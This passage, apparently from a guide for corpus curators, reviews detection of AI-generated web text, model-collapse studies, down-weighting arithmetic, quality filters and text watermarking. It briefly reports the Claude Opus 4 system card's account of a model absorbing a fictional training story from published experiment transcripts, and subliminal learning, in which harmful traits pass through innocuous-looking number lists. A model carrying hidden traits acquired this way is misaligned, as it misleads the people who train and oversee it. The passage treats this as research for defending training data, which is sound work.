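| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
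| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will shrink as models get better at imitating people, and that paraphrasing can shrink it further. The mathematics is undisputed, but it doesn't establish how small TV is for any real collection of text. A detector could also be useful even if TV is small. If TV is 0.2 and 24% of documents are synthetic, the best possible detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would miss 79% of the synthetic documents, but 87% of the documents it flags could still be synthetic.

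Nobody can calculate TV for real prose directly, because that would require the probability of every possible text. But every detector test sets a minimum for it. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught 90% of the style imitations and flagged no human passages, so TV for that material was about 0.9 or more, apart from sampling error. An AUROC also gives a minimum, by turning the formula round:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2 × AUROC)

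For the humanised federal passages, the AUROC of Binoculars implies a TV of at least 0.17, while Jev's implies at least 0.48. Most of Binoculars' failure was due to the detector itself, but someone who had tried only Binoculars might have thought that the text was close to the theoretical limit of detection. Similarly, two detectors missed more than 96% of the humanised abstracts, but this does not show that every method would fail.

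Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit for one text doesn't hold for many. If the texts are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between a human-written collection and a machine-generated one rises towards 1 as the collection grows, provided that it was above 0 for a single text.

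Suppose the only difference between human and machine texts is that a certain turn of phrase appears in 40% of human texts and 60% of machine texts. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0.2 for one text, which limits AUROC to 0.68. For 15 texts taken together, TV is 0.57 and the highest possible AUROC is 0.91. For 100 texts, TV is 0.96 and the highest possible AUROC is above 0.99. Long documents are easier to classify for a similar reason, since they contain many sentences, but the gain is smaller because sentences in one document depend on one another.

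A website that runs every page through the same humaniser comes fairly close to the conditions assumed in the reply. Pangram 3.2 still flagged 1.5% of the humanised versions of older abstracts. If the detector's errors were independent, a site with 100 such texts would have a 78% chance of at least one flag, compared with 1% for a site with 100 human texts and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A single flag would then be strong evidence that the whole site had been humanised.

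That calculation depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The true rate could be almost 1% even though none of the 306 original abstracts was falsely flagged. At 1%, a site with 100 human texts would have a 63% chance of at least one flag, so a flag would be almost worthless as evidence. The curator would need to know the rate for text like the site's to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

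The other conditions often fail in a crawl. Sites mix writers, and errors on their pages are often correlated. A publisher can also spread synthetic text over many sites and bylines, so the curator doesn't know that it belongs together. Pooling the whole corpus doesn't solve this, because its documents come from many sources. Pooling could in principle reveal how much disguised text there is, but only if the curator already had accurate error rates for each humaniser in use.

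Comparing style is weak evidence when a single article may have been planted under a real writer's name. The curator has only one sample, and comparing it with the writer's earlier work tests for the same resemblance that an imitator would have tried to create. A denial from the named writer would be better evidence than another attribution score.

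## What synthetic text does to the next model

How much effort a curator should put into removing synthetic text depends on how much it harms models trained on it. The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models get worse as they are trained on earlier models' output. Researchers have shown both that this can happen and that it can be avoided. Much of their disagreement is about what happens to the human-written data as successive models are trained.

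### A hundred rounds of copying

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. Start with 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then:

1. Calculate the mean and variance of the 100 numbers.
2. Draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Throw away the old numbers and repeat.

The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample is always a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so with 100 numbers the estimate is on average 1% too low. The expected variance is 0.99 after one round and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after 100 rounds, so the last model produces a narrower range of numbers. The mean also drifts because each round adds a random error that nothing corrects. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8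 of an original standard deviation from the true mean of 0.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the 1% bias, but in a typical run the variance still collapses, falling to about 0.36 after 100 rounds. The average over many runs stays at 1 only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the variance eventually reaches zero even with this correction, in a time roughly proportional to the sample size.

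They also studied a crude model of text, in which each new corpus draws its words at random according to their frequencies in the last one. A word that one corpus happens to miss can never come back. If a word occurs *λ* times in the original corpus, its chance of surviving *k* rounds is about 1 − e^(−*λgₖ*), where *g*₁ is 1 and each later *g* is 1 − e^(−previous *g*). This gives:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Still present after 10 rounds | Still present after 100 rounds |
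|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |

Rare words disappear long before common ones are at any risk.

### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that made model collapse famous. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* distinguishes early collapse, when a model starts to forget rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

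When each new generation trained without any of the original data, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. The averages understate how strange the text became. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

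This is good evidence that replacing human text with model output harms later models. It is weaker evidence about the web, where old pages remain after a developer trains a new model. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. That alone removes unusual wording. To test whether repetitive output explained the result, they penalised repeated phrases, but the later models then did even worse.

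### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the effects of replacing training data with synthetic text and of adding synthetic text to it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model wrote a synthetic collection of the same size. The next model's error rose from round to round when this collection replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they added it to everything collected so far.

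Accumulation also gives later models more data. To control for this, the researchers tried replacing the old data with ever larger synthetic collections. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered. However, the "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in very simple English, so the experiment can't show whether accumulation preserves the rare words and facts in a web crawl.

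The mathematical argument uses linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples whose answers contain random noise with variance *σ*². After *n* rounds, the expected error is

replacing: [*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)] × *n*

accumulating: [*σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The second sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The batch from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the data at that point, so its noise shifts the model by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The table sets the first model's error to 1. The last column shows what would happen under the same assumptions if every added batch were real.

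| Rounds | Replacing | Accumulating | All batches real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

After 100 rounds of accumulation, only 1% of the data is real, yet the error has risen by less than two thirds. Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the result beyond linear regression in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*. Accumulation limits the error even if nobody labels the synthetic data, which is encouraging for curators whose detectors miss much of it.

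Accumulation doesn't always work. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces, error still rose slowly with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Barzilai and Shamir (*When Models Don't Collapse*, 2025) proved that accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely.

### Why 1% synthetic data might still matter

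Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They trained a single model on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, in which the synthetic ones follow a slightly wrong rule. If there are far more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

error ≈ *σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is now the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² is the average squared gap between the right answer and the one the synthetic data teaches. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With *σ*² = 1, *d* = 100 and *c*² = 1, the formula gives:

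| Training examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |

A 1% share of synthetic text hardly matters with 10,000 training examples, but with 100 million it makes the error about 100 times larger than with clean data. Dohmatob and colleagues write that even 1% can cause collapse, by which they mean that the model stops improving as the dataset grows, although it may still be a very good model.

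The two groups' results are compatible because the groups assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each round adds fresh random noise, so errors from different rounds partly cancel out. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that all the synthetic examples are wrong in the same way, so adding more never cancels the error.

The two groups also judge success differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays below some limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as data grows. In the accumulation table, adding 99 synthetic batches raised the error from 1 to 1.63, while adding 99 real ones would have cut it to 0.01. The model therefore avoided collapse by the first standard but could fairly be said to have collapsed by the second.

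The web probably has both kinds of error. Chatbots share habits and misconceptions, so their mistakes won't all cancel out. But people also keep adding new human text, which neither calculation includes. How much the shared mistakes matter depends on *c*², which nobody has measured for web text. Dohmatob and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2 models trained on children's stories. Mixing in synthetic stories slowed the gains from extra data, but the researchers predicted the plateau instead of observing it.

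### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers use the term for a catastrophic rise in error, some for any rise, and others for a rise without limit. Other definitions include lost variety, lost rare cases, smaller gains from extra data, and output unlike anything in the original data.

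Researchers can look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model collapsed. In one study of image models, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Even the bell-curve example is ambiguous. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with the corrected variance estimate, the expected distance between the model and the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting mean causes this, not the loss of rare values. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) adds that in any single run the distance almost certainly settles at a finite value. The average grows only because a few runs drift extremely far. Ott also shows that the variance does not shrink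 to zero if the number of samples grows fast enough, for example by doubling every round.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect a catastrophic rise in error, because real developers keep their old data and add to it. They calculate that in the word-drawing process, humanity could train trillions of models before the text shrank to a single repeated word. They do expect models to lose rare material, but can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so their paper isn't a neutral review, but the forecast seems reasonable. Models have improved greatly since 2023 while synthetic text has spread to about a quarter of web pages. This is evidence against rapid collapse, but we can learn little from it about rare knowledge, which average scores can easily miss.

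### One round of pretraining

A curator usually wants to know how synthetic text will affect the next model, rather than one trained many generations later. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of data. They mixed Common Crawl pages with two kinds of text written by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first was web pages rephrased in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. The second was new textbook chapters on topics taken from Common Crawl.

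| Synthetic text | Used alone | 67% of the mixture | 33% of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages | No real gain over web text | Better than web text | Reached the same error as web text 5–10 times faster on large datasets |
| Textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | Worse than web text | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% in small training runs and rose with scale. Pages rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made better training data than those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and did worse on the Wikipedia-like pages.

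These results contradict the idea that any synthetic text must harm a model. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, almost every mixture had a lower predicted final error than web text alone. The extrapolation is long, however, and a harmful plateau could lie beyond the sizes they tested.

The comparison also favours synthetic text, because the Common Crawl pages were unfiltered. Rewriting a messy page in clear English cleans it, and Kang and colleagues liken the process to aggressive filtering. The gain could be smaller for a corpus such as Olmo 3's, which is already heavily filtered. Kang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text but did little testing of what the models could do, and they studied only one round of training.

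The synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl did, which fits the worry about rare material. Training on a mixture of the two still worked better than training on Common Crawl alone, so the cleaner writing apparently made up for the lost variety, at least on average.

### Synthetic data that someone has checked

Developers usually filter model output before training on it, using a grammar checker, human reviewers or a stronger model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether such filtering prevents collapse over many rounds of retraining. They trained an image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. The generated digits degenerated without a filter, but with one they looked about as good after 40 rounds as those from a generator trained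 on all 60,000 real images.

The improvement came from information the checker supplied. In the mathematical model, the checker has an estimate of the right answer and accepts only examples close enough to it. At first, this helps by removing bad examples. In the long run, the trained model converges on the checker's estimate, including any error in it. A stricter checker changes only how fast this happens. If developers selected training text with a chatbot that rated formal prose higher, for instance, repeated filtering could gradually remove informal writing.

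Averages can also hide losses. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic school maths problems. The model improved in some areas where it was already strong, such as problems about money, but got worse in weak areas such as algebra and scheduling.

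Luo and colleagues generated problems aimed at a model's weaknesses and had a stronger model check the answers. Training one small Qwen model on these problems raised its average score on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for training on human data. The gain is modest, but it shows that well-chosen synthetic data can be at least as useful as human data for a narrow purpose.

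### Why this says little about web text

The synthetic text in these studies differs greatly from the synthetic text in a crawl. Kang and colleagues chose the model, the prompts and the share of synthetic text, and based the text on pages from across Common Crawl. On the web, publishers make those choices for their own reasons. A content farm writes about whatever attracts searches and advertising, so it may publish many articles on choosing a mattress and none on a village festival. It also has little reason to check whether its articles are true.

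People often discard a chatbot's worst answers before publishing on the web, and a curator's quality filter removes more. But a filter that favours fluent prose, as Olmo 3's may, will keep a fluent article with invented facts. The benefits of deliberately made synthetic data are therefore a poor reason to keep synthetic web pages, but experiments in which models train on their own raw output don't prove that such pages are harmful.

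*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, cites evidence that a model becomes more fragile when its synthetic data comes from only a few sources. A crawl contains text from many models, but if a few popular chatbots wrote most of that text, their shared habits would dominate it.

Models also train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to any model that trains on its output. They prove, for linear regression and some broader methods, that errors stay under control if reliable data reaches every model, directly or through other models. A model that learns only from itself can spoil the models that learn from it, even those with another, reliable source. This is a reason to worry about sites whose text comes from repeatedly rewriting other synthetic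 pages, though real language models are far more complicated than those in the proof.

A more direct test would train two models on equally large samples of a recent crawl. One sample would keep its synthetic pages, and the other would replace them with human-written pages of similar topic and length. The difference between the models would show how synthetic text that nobody selected affects a model after one round of training, if the detector separated synthetic from human-written pages accurately enough.

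### Harms that don't need many generations

Synthetic text can pass on errors in a single round of training. Suppose a chatbot invents a date for a battle and 500 sites publish the claim in different words. Deduplication won't merge the pages because their wording doesn't overlap enough, so the next model is trained on what look like 500 sources.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes fiction spreading in a similar way. Researchers had published transcripts from experiments that gave an earlier Claude model a made-up account of its own training. The transcripts got into the pretraining data for Claude Opus 4, and an early version of the new model sometimes repeated details from the story, such as the name of an invented company, Jones Foods. Although the transcripts were honest, openly published research, they misled the model about itself, and a curator who looked only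 for spam or disguised text would have missed them.

Another plausible harm is that a model trained on uniform prose could produce a narrower range of styles. Dolezal and colleagues found no clear sign that AI text has made the web's style more uniform, but such a change would also make stylometry less reliable.

Synthetic text may do the most damage in languages with little text online. A word that occurs 10,000 times in an English corpus might occur ten times in a small language's corpus, where it would be far more likely to disappear in the word-drawing process. Each bad page also makes up a larger share of the corpus. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that, according to the volunteer who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia, people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, many of them with machine translation. A model trained on those pages would learn mistakes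 that few other texts could correct. Detectors also work worse outside English, so curators have more trouble finding synthetic text in these languages.

Models can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

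The trait generally failed to transfer when the two models had different starting points, so the risk is probably small for a developer who trains a new model from scratch on web text. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on output from a closely related one, because even careful reading of the text would not reveal the trait.

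## Deciding whether to remove, down-weight or keep flagged text

A wrong byline or date is rarely a reason to delete a text. A language model can learn as much from a human-written article under the wrong name as from one under the right name, so the curator can blank the false name or date and keep the rest. The exception is a corpus with a date limit, such as talkie's, where the curator has to remove anything written after the limit.

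A curator can delete text that a detector flags as synthetic, sample it less often (down-weighting), or keep it with a label. The curator can also use only text from before 2022, or ignore authorship and rely on quality filters.

### What each choice does to a million pages

The table applies the error rates from the earlier precision example to one million pages, of which 24% are synthetic.

| Action | Human pages kept | Synthetic pages kept | Synthetic share of the rest |
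|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 760,000 | 240,000 | 24.0% |
| Delete what Open Pangram flags | 725,800 | 67,200 | 8.5% |
| Keep a random quarter of what Open Pangram flags | 734,350 | 110,400 | 13.1% |
| Delete only what Open Pangram and Binoculars both flag | 757,720 | 100,800 | 11.7% |
| Delete what Pangram 4 flags | 759,924 | 31,200 | 3.9% |

Requiring two flags before removing a page preserves more human pages here, and removes more synthetic ones, than keeping a random quarter of flagged pages. That advantage disappears on pages from late 2026 because Binoculars misses most text from several new models. Pangram 4 gives the best result but costs far more to run.

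Down-weighting looks like a sensible compromise, but simple arithmetic is against it. Suppose a page has probability *p* of being synthetic and the curator keeps it with probability *w*. If *B* is the harm from keeping a synthetic page and *C* the harm from losing a human one, then

expected harm = *wpB* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)*C*

This is a straight line in *w*, so its lowest point is always at 0 or 1. Deleting the page or keeping it at full weight therefore does at least as well as down-weighting it.

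Down-weighting can still be the better choice when the total harm isn't the sum of the harms from each page. If a corpus has only five pages about a village festival, all on one site whose template triggers the detector, deletion removes all five. Keeping each page with a probability of one in four leaves at least one 76% of the time, and one page may be enough to preserve the facts.

Labelling is the safest choice where nobody has measured the false-positive rate, as in many small languages, or where error rates differ between groups of writers. It also takes little storage. A four-byte score for each of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's pool would take up about 39 gigabytes. However, someone still has to decide later what to train on.

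### A test of down-weighting

There is little direct evidence that removing synthetic text improves a model. The pruning test by Myakala and colleagues could not show whether removal repairs damage, because the model had not got worse in the first place. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran a more useful test in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, where models did get worse without intervention.

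The detector is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classification, trained on ten kinds of writing and text from 27 models. It reached an AUROC of 0.986 on material similar to its training data and 0.943 on four new kinds of writing with synthetic text from GPT-4. Accuracy fell further, from 95% to 86%.

The experiment then went as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 512 tokens.
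2. Give the model the first half of each block and have it write the second half.
3. Mix these synthetic blocks with human ones, without labels.
4. Score every block with the detector, and draw a training set in which human-looking blocks are more likely to appear.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on that set, and repeat until there are ten generations, counting the first.

If *qᵢ* is the detector's probability that block *i* is synthetic, the block's chance of selection on each draw is

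*wᵢ* = (1 − *qᵢ*)ᵇ / Σⱼ (1 − *qⱼ*)ᵇ

The exponent *b* is 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the detector's best threshold. Here *t* was 0.8674, so *b* was about 7.5. Drayson and colleagues drew 1.5 times as many blocks as the pool contained and allowed each block to appear up to ten times.

Because the exponent is so large, the weights fall steeply as *q* rises. A block with a *q* of 0.1 is 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with a *q* of 0.5, and about 16 million times as likely as one with a *q* of 0.9. In practice, the method deletes confidently flagged text and repeats text that looks human.

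The table gives perplexity on real Wikipedia text (lower is better) for a mixture of one third human text, one third text from the newest model and one third text from earlier models. GPT-2 has 117 million parameters and SmolLM2 has 360 million.

| Model and how it chose words | First generation | Last, all data | Last, weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 29.3 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
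| GPT-2, from all tokens | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, slightly favouring likely tokens | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Weighting prevented most of the damage. Across all the mixtures and decoding methods, it lowered the last model's perplexity by 1.5% to 7.4% compared with training on everything, apart from one outlier of 25.7%. Results on other measures were less consistent. When SmolLM2 slightly favoured likely tokens, weighting made its text less similar to human writing in two of three mixtures.

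When the pool held equal amounts of human and synthetic text, weighted sampling beat even perfect removal of the synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but a difference in the amount of training may be a simpler explanation. The weighted training set was three times the size of the human collection, so it could include the same human blocks several times. If the model with perfect removal was trained on each human block only once, as the setup suggests, it had much less training. Repeating its human text three times would have made the comparison fairer.

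Drayson and colleagues also used small models and only fine-tuned them. All the human text came from Wikipedia's better articles, and all the synthetic text in the training pool came from GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Their writing is far easier to recognise than a 2026 chatbot's. A detector that misclassifies a new chatbot's prose as human would give it high weights, and this method could then repeat that prose up to ten times. Curators who try weighted sampling should therefore cap the repeats much lower unless they have tested the detector on current models.

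### When a larger corpus beats a cleaner one

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether developers with enough computing power should filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, in some cases for many passes over the data.

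For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the unfiltered text, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. When Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages with the words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model ended up better than without them in every run but one. In that run, shuffled text outnumbered normal text eight to one, and the model was still improving when training stopped. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can also keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text.

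For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that training on unfiltered text would begin to outperform filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Below that, they expect filtering to remain important.

The pool came from crawls before 2023 and probably contained very little synthetic text, so it is not evidence that such text is harmless. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether more would be harmful. They expect harm from text that looks reliable but is false. To measure how common such text was, they searched the pool for documents relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify them. On average, between 2.0 and 5.9 documents per question supported the right answer, and at most 0.23 contradicted it. Chatbots that repeat the same invented fact on many sites could increase the share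 of documents that contradict the right answer.

The study strengthens the case against deleting human-written pages that a detector flags because they are repetitive or badly extracted. A large model can probably learn something from them.

### What quality filters let through

Nearly every developer already uses quality filters, so relying on them requires no extra work. Text known to be nonsense is a good test of whether they are enough. Some website owners who object to AI companies taking their text run crawler traps, which feed automated visitors an endless supply of generated pages. One trap, Nepenthes, strings words together according to which words followed which in a sample text. Another tool, Poison Fountain, produces fluent text with deliberate errors.

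Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. They also searched part of FineWeb, a corpus Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. The page mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence.

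Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the filters behind three well-known corpora and measured how much of each kind of text survived.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes pages from Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

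The Common Crawl crawls searched contained 36 Nepenthes pages. At a 3% survival rate, about one should appear in FineWeb, and the search found one. One page of gibberish in 443 million documents will not harm a model.

The Poison Fountain result is more worrying because a larger share of its text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters than of the ordinary crawl, even though human checkers found errors in about 70% of a sample. This is partly because only 28% of the ordinary crawl was in English. When the filters did remove Poison Fountain text, it was mostly because it was laid out like technical documentation, and they removed real documentation for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to a document's form, not its correctness. Quality filters alone are therefore unlikely to remove fluent chatbot articles with invented facts.

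### What the makers of open corpora do

According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face looked into synthetic text in 2024 and decided to leave it in its published training corpus. Its researchers knew of no foolproof detector, so they counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often used, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until a crawl in spring 2023 and then rose steeply.

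Hugging Face trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters, two for each crawl, on 27 billion tokens each. Models trained on the last few crawls performed well, so synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm. Hugging Face cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs. Crawls also differ in many other ways, and the company could not explain why some earlier ones had produced weak models.

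The Allen Institute for AI doesn't check authorship in its web crawl either, but it deliberately adds synthetic text. In the second training stage described in *Olmo 3*, three synthetic maths collections supply nearly 7% of the 100 billion tokens. These policies are compatible because the institute chose what the maths collections would contain.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, took a stricter approach. They built a corpus of eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources. They avoided datasets written by language models because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on copyrighted text. They left out whole sources when they doubted that the stated licence came from the real copyright holder, and manually checked the 1,000 largest web domains. A curator could check bylines the same way, by source instead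 of by document. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the corpus performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of that size, so carefully selected text can still train a competent model. The corpus probably still contains some synthetic text, because Kandpal and colleagues collected it in late 2024 and did not check who wrote each web page.

*Apertus* (2025) removed whole sites from a multilingual model's training data. If a site had blocked any of several AI crawlers, its pages were deleted from every crawl back to 2013, which reduced the English data from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. This shows that removing whole sites from a large corpus is practical. Deleting a site's older pages makes sense when the owner objects to AI training, but it would be a poor rule for synthetic text, because a site that uses a chatbot now may have published good human writing in 2013.

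### Archive dates

The simplest way to exclude synthetic text is to use only pages archived before 2022. Common Crawl records when it fetched each page, so a publisher cannot backdate the copy. This works only if the curator uses the text from the archived copy, because the content at that address may have changed since.

A date cut-off needs no detector and lets through almost no chatbot text, but it deletes a lot of human writing. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 35% of English pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Dropping all pages from that period would remove nearly two human pages for every one with AI text. The model would also get no training data on later events.

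Old crawls still contain plenty of text. The 240-trillion-token pool that Mohri and colleagues sampled ends before 2023, and a strict filter reduces it to about 3.8 trillion tokens. They cite research that found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same data, so a developer could train on roughly 15 trillion tokens before repetition became a serious problem. A reasonable compromise is to take general knowledge from old crawls and add recent pages only from sites that have passed a check. For a language with little text online, even that may discard too much.

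### Watermarks and signed files

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's output. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains Claude's method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally picks one at random. With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick. Anyone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match the key more often than expected by chance.

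Suppose a passage has 40 places where two words would do equally well, and a watermark's key favours one word at each. Unmarked text would match the key about 20 times. It would match 30 times or more in only about one passage in 900, so 30 matches would be good evidence of a watermark. With only eight such places, six or more matches would occur by chance in 14% of passages. Real watermarks are more complicated, but they are hard to detect in short texts for the same reason, and in code and factual statements, which leave little choice of words.

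Claude's watermark survives copying and some light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it. It can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, and Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) notes that quoted passages can carry it too. A curator who deleted every marked page would therefore lose some human work.

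For now, most curators couldn't check for the watermark anyway. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some businesses. All current Claude models add the watermark, but several older ones may not add it reliably when a user changes the settings that control randomness. A missing watermark also doesn't rule out text from other companies' models, which need their own keys, or synthetic pages written before marking began.

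Signed metadata is even less useful for a text corpus, because text copied from a chatbot into a web page carries none. Claude attaches a signed record to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, under an open standard called C2PA. Anyone can check this record, but converting or re-saving the file can remove it.

These marks exist largely because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. According to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, the duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and providers of systems already on the market before then got a grace period until December 2. The duty belongs to the model's provider, not the company that publishes the text, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.

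Publishers have separate labelling duties, but these have large gaps. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that a fully AI-written article can still appear without a visible label. A label is therefore good evidence of AI use, but a missing label isn't evidence either way. Watermarks may become much more useful for crawls from 2027 onwards if developers open their detectors to curators. They won't help with synthetic pages already archived from 2023 to mid-2026, unless the developer marked the text when it was generated.

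### One site, from scores to action

In this invented example, a home-repair site has 400 pages in a corpus, but the method and error rates come from He and Govindan and the tests of Pangram 4. The curator looks up when Common Crawl first stored each page, then runs the 15-page Binoculars test separately on the old and new pages.

| | First archived 2015–2021 | First archived 2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
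| Pages | 150 | 250 |
| Lowest decile of scores | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Median score | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Highest decile of scores | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| Result | Not mostly synthetic | Mostly synthetic |

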